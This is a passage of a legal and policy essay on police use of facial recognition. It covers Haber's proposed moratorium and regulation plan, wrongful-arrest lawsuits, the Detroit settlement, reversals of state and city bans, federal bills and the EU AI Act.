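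The ruling is an early decision by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still win on the evidence, and officers can usually appeal a denial of immunity before trial. The ruling concerns a match with no corroboration, so it doesn't settle how much additional evidence police need.

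### Lineups and hidden searches

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search returned her photo and the victim corroborated the match by picking her out of a lineup. Judge Judith Levy found the arrest and Woodruff's time in jail "troubling for many reasons" (Insurance Journal, 2025), but dismissed her suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. If police can satisfy the Constitution by showing a witness a lookalike found by the software, the rule in *Osorio* will be easy to get around.

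Robert Dillon's suit tests whether a lineup can still justify a warrant when police omit evidence against issuing it. Dillon sued the Jacksonville Beach police and two sheriff's offices on 10 June 2026. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant omitted the poor quality of the probe image, the licence plate records, Dillon's denial and physical differences between him and the suspect. Woodruff's loss suggests that these omissions may matter more to Dillon's case than the facial recognition match.

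Jason Killinger's case, in federal court in Nevada, is simpler. A Reno officer arrested him after a casino's system reported a match. In January 2026 the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer agreed that a match needed corroboration and that he had none. His testimony is strong evidence that he lacked probable cause. Killinger also alleges a systemic failure in the department, which he would need to prove to hold the city responsible.

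All of these plaintiffs knew about the face search. Yu and Wessler say that Maryland police concealed a face search from the court that issued a warrant for Kimberlee Williams. The same issue arose in the Ohio prosecution of a man named Tolbert. After a killing in Cleveland in February 2024, police sent video from a convenience store to a state intelligence group, which ran a Clearview search. The ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns* says the search returned "multiple photos of multiple people." Police focused on Tolbert and got a warrant to search his home without telling the judge about the face search.

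Police found a gun in the home and said it was the murder weapon. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that the trial judge excluded the evidence because police had not disclosed the face search, and that prosecutors appealed. In June 2026, defense lawyers were still saying that the case could force clearer disclosure, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026). Unlike Osorio, Tolbert may have been the right man. Excluding the gun could let a murderer go free, so the case is a harder test of whether courts will insist on disclosure.

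### Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams

Robert Williams's lawsuit produced stricter rules than any of these rulings. Under a settlement announced in June 2024, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a match followed by a lineup. Police must have independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they show a witness the suspect's photo.

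The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant, and to train officers about its risks, including higher error rates for people of color. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. These terms address the weak corroboration that Woodruff could not overcome in court. But the settlement sets no precedent and binds only Detroit.

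### How far the cases answer Haber

*Osorio* weakens Haber's claim that the Fourth Amendment is of little use. If an arrest based on an unchecked match was illegal, it may matter little to the person jailed that the search was legal. The ruling also shows that qualified immunity need not block a claim just because the technology is new. If more courts agree, a rule that makes police check matches will most benefit Black people, provided they receive more of the false ones. The Fourth Amendment can then reduce a racial harm without requiring anyone to prove racism.

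But the remedy comes late. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville case, in which a wrongful arrest cost a man $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. Damages might repay the money, but they would do nothing for people whom police questioned or watched because of a false match without arresting them.

These rulings do not affect Haber's equal protection argument. Dillon, who is white, can bring the same kind of claim as Woodruff, who is Black, because the claim depends on the evidence for the arrest, not on why the software matched them. The rulings would not give a claim to guilty Black suspects whom police had correctly identified, even if police searched almost exclusively for Black suspects.

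## Haber's three-stage plan and the debate over bans

Lawsuits can compensate people after a wrongful arrest, but Haber wants Congress to act before police make one. His plan has three stages.

### The three stages

In the first stage, Congress would pass a moratorium on government use of recognition technology and stop funding it. Haber is inconsistent about the moratorium's scope. In one place he wants to stop all government use, which would include passport checks at airports, and in another he wants to stop only uses related to crime.

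Courts would also have to treat face search results as unreliable and inadmissible, even in past cases. Haber's wording leaves unclear whether this rule would exclude only the match itself or also what police found after it, such as a witness or a gun. Excluding only the match would change little, because prosecutors usually rely on the later evidence, but excluding both could reopen thousands of cases and free some guilty people.

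In the second stage, a single federal office would study whether the benefits of face searches outweigh the harms. Congress could make an exception to the ban only if the office found that they do, so the burden of proof would fall on the technology's supporters. But the office would be studying a tool that American police had stopped using. It could test software, read old case files and compare how many crimes police solved before and after the ban, though that number changes for many other reasons. It would probably learn more by comparing states with different rules, which is possible because of the state and city laws that Haber dismisses as "merely bandages."

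In the third stage, police could use the technology to identify suspects, under these rules:

- Federal law would set a minimum level of protection for biometric data held by companies.
- Error rates would have to be low and equal across groups. Nobody could use a system if its training data or gallery lacked diversity or misrepresented any group.
- Independent researchers would test every product, and police could not use one that failed. NIST's current tests are voluntary.
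- Before adopting a product, police would publish an impact statement on how well they expected it to work and which groups it might harm, compared with the alternatives.
- Police would disclose their searches to the people affected, to courts and to the public. A suspect would also learn about the other candidates the software had returned.
- Police would need a warrant for every use.
- Companies could not run searches for police without a court order.
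- Officers and agencies that broke the rules would face penalties.

Some of these rules would have effects that Haber does not mention. Mugshot galleries overrepresent Black people, so a literal ban on unrepresentative galleries would rule out the photos that police search most. Disclosing the other candidates in the search results would let lawyers for a defendant like Tolbert in Ohio investigate them, but it would also give defendants the names of innocent people. A judge could reduce that risk by letting only the lawyers see the names.

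### Live surveillance and emergencies

Haber's plan would not legalize live facial recognition, which he thinks no democracy should allow. He finds emergencies harder. He thinks it would be implausible to forbid police to use the technology to find terrorists during an attack on the country, so he asks Congress to set strict rules for such cases. He suggests that a court could issue a special warrant to search for a missing child this way, especially if the child's caregiver consents.

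But a caregiver can't consent for everyone else. Ferguson (2021), a law review article on facial recognition and the Fourth Amendment by the American law professor Andrew Ferguson, points out that cameras used to find one child have to scan every other face in the area. An emergency exception also requires someone to install the cameras and software beforehand. Police would then have a real-time surveillance system that they were supposed to leave off except in emergencies, and a later Congress could let them use it more widely.

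### The companies' pause

Until Congress acts, Haber hopes that companies and public pressure will slow police adoption. He is encouraged that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all pulled back in June 2020. Amazon planned a one-year pause to give Congress time to pass a law, then extended it indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until there was a federal law grounded in human rights, and in 2024 it also barred them from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Despite its withdrawal, IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching.

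These decisions did little to stop police searches, because police could still buy from Clearview, Idemia, NEC and others. Haber anticipated this, noting that the big companies were only a tiny fraction of the suppliers. A company that mainly sells face searches to police has much less reason to stop than the companies that withdrew, which had other businesses to protect.

### Permanent bans, warrants and internal rules

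The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog want a permanent ban that also covers private companies. They argue that people in public rely on obscurity, because strangers can see their faces but can't easily find out who they are. Facial recognition removes that protection, and they doubt that legal limits would hold once the technology was everywhere. Haber agrees with them that waiting for the Supreme Court would take too long. But he compares face searches to other biometric methods, such as fingerprinting, which police use under rules.

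Many civil rights groups object more to the policing than to the software. New America's joint statement *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* argues that better accuracy would not solve the basic problem, because face recognition gives more power to an institution with a long history of racial discrimination. Haber accepts much of this and writes that his rules would not solve every problem, but he thinks warrants, disclosure and penalties could reduce misuse enough to make identification acceptable. Someone who expects police to evade those rules has good reason to prefer a permanent ban.

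Ferguson's position is closest to Haber's, and Haber takes several rules from him, including mandatory testing and an annual public report on searches. Ferguson would ban general surveillance of faces in public, with exceptions for emergencies, but would let police search stored photos with a warrant. He would not first require police to stop using facial recognition while Congress studies it.

Haber also cites Ferguson's "probable cause-plus" standard when he discusses warrants for identification. Under this standard, which resembles the rules for wiretaps, an officer would have to swear to probable cause, show that no other investigative method would work, limit the collection of other people's faces and document the process. But Ferguson's 2021 article proposes the standard for face tracking, which means following a known person through video footage, and says he would rather ban tracking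 altogether. For identification, he would require an ordinary probable-cause warrant and allow searches only in serious felony cases. The extra conditions fit tracking better because it involves city camera footage of crowds of bystanders rather than a mugshot gallery. Haber leaves the exact standard open and does not commit to a serious-crime limit.

Police departments generally want to keep using face searches under their own rules. In one of their best-known successes, police in Maryland used a face search to identify the gunman in the 2018 Capital Gazette newspaper shooting after he refused to give his name. He was already in custody, so the search saved time but did not lead to his capture. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, opposes the federal moratorium bill, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Federal Ban on Facial Recognition Reintroduced; SIA Opposes, Speaks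 Out*.

Success stories leave out the searches that led nowhere and the cases that police would have solved anyway. Better evidence comes from a 2024 article in the journal *Cities* by some of the researchers who, in 2022, had linked facial recognition to a wider racial gap in arrests. They followed 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that police use of the technology was associated with lower levels of serious violence and fewer homicides. It did not widen the racial gap in arrests for violent crimes.

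Following the same cities over time is a stronger method than the single-year comparison of 2022, because it removes the effect of lasting differences between cities. Departments may still have adopted facial recognition along with other changes that reduced violence. If the finding holds up, though, a moratorium would lead to more deaths, and many of the victims would be Black, since Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be murdered. Anyone carrying out Haber's second stage would have to weigh those deaths against the wrongful arrests.

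### Could a moratorium work?

Haber asks Congress for a moratorium on police facial recognition, although he writes that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to stop a technology already in use. The strongest defense of his proposal is that a moratorium can work even if some officers evade it. Police need a supplier, a budget and evidence they can use in court, and Haber's first stage would take away all three. He admits that an officer could still upload a photo to PimEyes. But officers who have to hide their searches from prosecutors will probably run fewer of them.

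San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin restricted it in 2020. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in both cities got around these rules by asking neighboring police forces to run searches for them. A national moratorium would prevent this, which supports Haber's preference for federal law.

Voters and councils have also weakened bans. In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E by 54% to 46%, expanding police use of cameras and drones. According to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E, Limit Police Department Administrative Task Time*, the measure lets police install facial recognition cameras without approval from the city's elected board. Mission Local (2024) reported that the city attorney's office had warned of a loophole in the city's 2019 ban.

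New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. The Washington Post later found that its police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, despite the city's limits. Virginia imposed a near-total ban on local police use of the technology in 2021 and replaced it with rules a year later. Vermont has kept a statewide ban since 2020, with an exception for the sexual exploitation of children.

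These reversals make a national moratorium look fragile, since Congress could repeal it after a single surge in crime. They also weaken the case that a permanent ban would be safer than regulation, because lawmakers could repeal a ban too.

Haber's plan also has a constitutional problem because it relies on Congress being able to order state and local police to stop using facial recognition. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not tell states what laws to pass or make their officers run a federal program, though it has upheld federal laws that regulate states and private parties alike. A moratorium that applied only to governments would therefore be easier to challenge than one that also covered companies.

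The main moratorium bill in Congress, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, avoids this problem by withholding certain grants from states and cities that do not pass similar bans. It would ban federal use directly. The first version, in 2020, targeted a major police grant program and had no time limit, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020). A police department could keep using facial recognition if it could do without the grants.

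Democratic lawmakers reintroduced the bill in 2021, 2023 and September 2026. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the latest version covers voices and gait as well as faces, as Haber wanted, and makes information that agencies collect in violation of the ban inadmissible. Unlike Haber's plan, this rule does not affect past cases. Only another act of Congress could lift the ban, and the bill omits his second stage, in which a federal office decides whether the technology deserves an exception. The sponsors say that Black, Brown and Asian people could be up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. That figure is the top of the range NIST found in verification, not a typical figure for police searches.

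Another bill, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025, resembles Haber's third stage. Sponsored by the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and others, it would regulate police use without stopping it first. The version Lieu introduced in 2022 would have required a warrant, limited searches to serious violent felonies and made NIST test the software. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) lists the new bill as pending in a House committee since July 2025.

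Congress has passed neither bill, and federal use has grown. Immigration officers now use a facial recognition app on their phones. Until late 2025, Customs and Border Protection offered a related app to state and local police working with immigration authorities, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition*. In February 2026, Democrats introduced a narrower bill that would ban immigration agencies from using the technology. The privacy group EPIC (2026) endorsed the bill. Haber wanted Congress to act before face searches became a normal part of police work, which gets harder the longer Congress waits.

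### Would the ban ever end?

Haber would end the ban only for software whose error rates are low and equal across groups. The best verification algorithms still produce many times more false positives for some groups than for others. If "equal" means identical, the temporary ban could become permanent. Microsoft's policy shows how this can happen. In 2020 the company said it would not sell facial recognition to police until Congress passed a suitable law, and Congress still has not passed one.

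The best reply is to interpret "equal" as "close enough for police searches." Congress could set a maximum gap in false positives, measured with surveillance stills and galleries like the ones police use. In 2019, NIST found several search algorithms with no detectable gap, so some products might pass. Haber could also argue that if none passed, police should not be using them. But then he would be defending a permanent ban, which he considers unrealistic.

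Virginia's 2022 law shows why it matters what an accuracy test measures. It requires an algorithm to find at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test, with "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. The 98% rule limits missed matches but not false positives. The second rule could cover false positives, but "minimal" doesn't specify how large a gap is allowed.

### Why require a warrant?

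Courts might not require a warrant for a face search, but Congress can demand more than the Constitution does, as it has with wiretaps. As another example, Ferguson cites the Department of Justice, which began requiring warrants for devices that locate a phone by imitating a cell tower. Police had previously used these devices under a lower standard.

Ferguson's main argument is that if police need no justification, they can automate face searches and run every face from every body camera through a gallery. A warrant ties each search to a particular crime. It also creates a written record, which defense lawyers can use to check whether police altered the photo or departed from their procedures. This would help people like Kimberlee Williams, in whose case police concealed a face search from a court.

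Ferguson thinks police could get these warrants without much trouble, since in serious cases they often have a picture of someone committing a crime. That makes a warrant requirement practical for police, but it also limits the protection. Detroit police had video of the theft they blamed on Robert Williams, so a judge would probably have approved the search, and the mistake came afterwards. A rule limiting searches to violent crimes would have prevented it, as would a rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest.

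Ferguson also expects police to have probable cause to believe that the suspect is in the gallery. They will often lack it, because they don't know who the suspect is. Judges who applied this requirement strictly would have to refuse many searches of mugshots. They could more easily approve a search of licence photos, since most adults have a licence, even though that search exposes far more innocent people to a false match.

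Warrants are also poorly suited to addressing the racial bias that most concerns Haber. A judge who sees one application at a time can't tell that 97% of a department's requests concern Black people. The public reports that Haber borrows from Ferguson would show that pattern, so they may do more about racial recognition than warrants would.

States have tried both kinds of limit. Montana passed a warrant requirement in 2023, and Utah has one too. Since October 2024, Maryland has restricted face searches to a list of serious crimes, including violent crimes and human trafficking. It also forbids police to rely on a match alone for probable cause. Maryland's approach better addresses the known wrongful arrests, many of which involved theft or fraud and rested on little evidence beyond a resemblance.

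### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes live identification from later searches, as Haber does. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or other imminent threats to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants these exceptions must write them into national law, and police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority. The exceptions cover both of Haber's hard cases, but the exception for suspects is much broader than he would allow.

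The act is more lenient than Haber's plan on later searches. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, but they don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime, which is the search for which Haber wants a warrant. The act does forbid police to make decisions that harm someone based solely on a match, and it requires annual reports on these searches. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

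The act regulates galleries more strictly than American law does. It bans companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its own. Haber would require court orders before such a company could work with police, and he hopes that privacy law will discourage scraping.

### The article's reception

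Haber's article has had little visible influence on this debate. No American legislature has adopted his sequence of a ban, a federal study and then regulation, and no other scholar seems to have published a full reply to the plan. Some later bills and laws resemble parts of it, but that is weak evidence of influence, because lawmakers had proposed a moratorium before the article appeared and Ferguson had already argued for warrants and testing.
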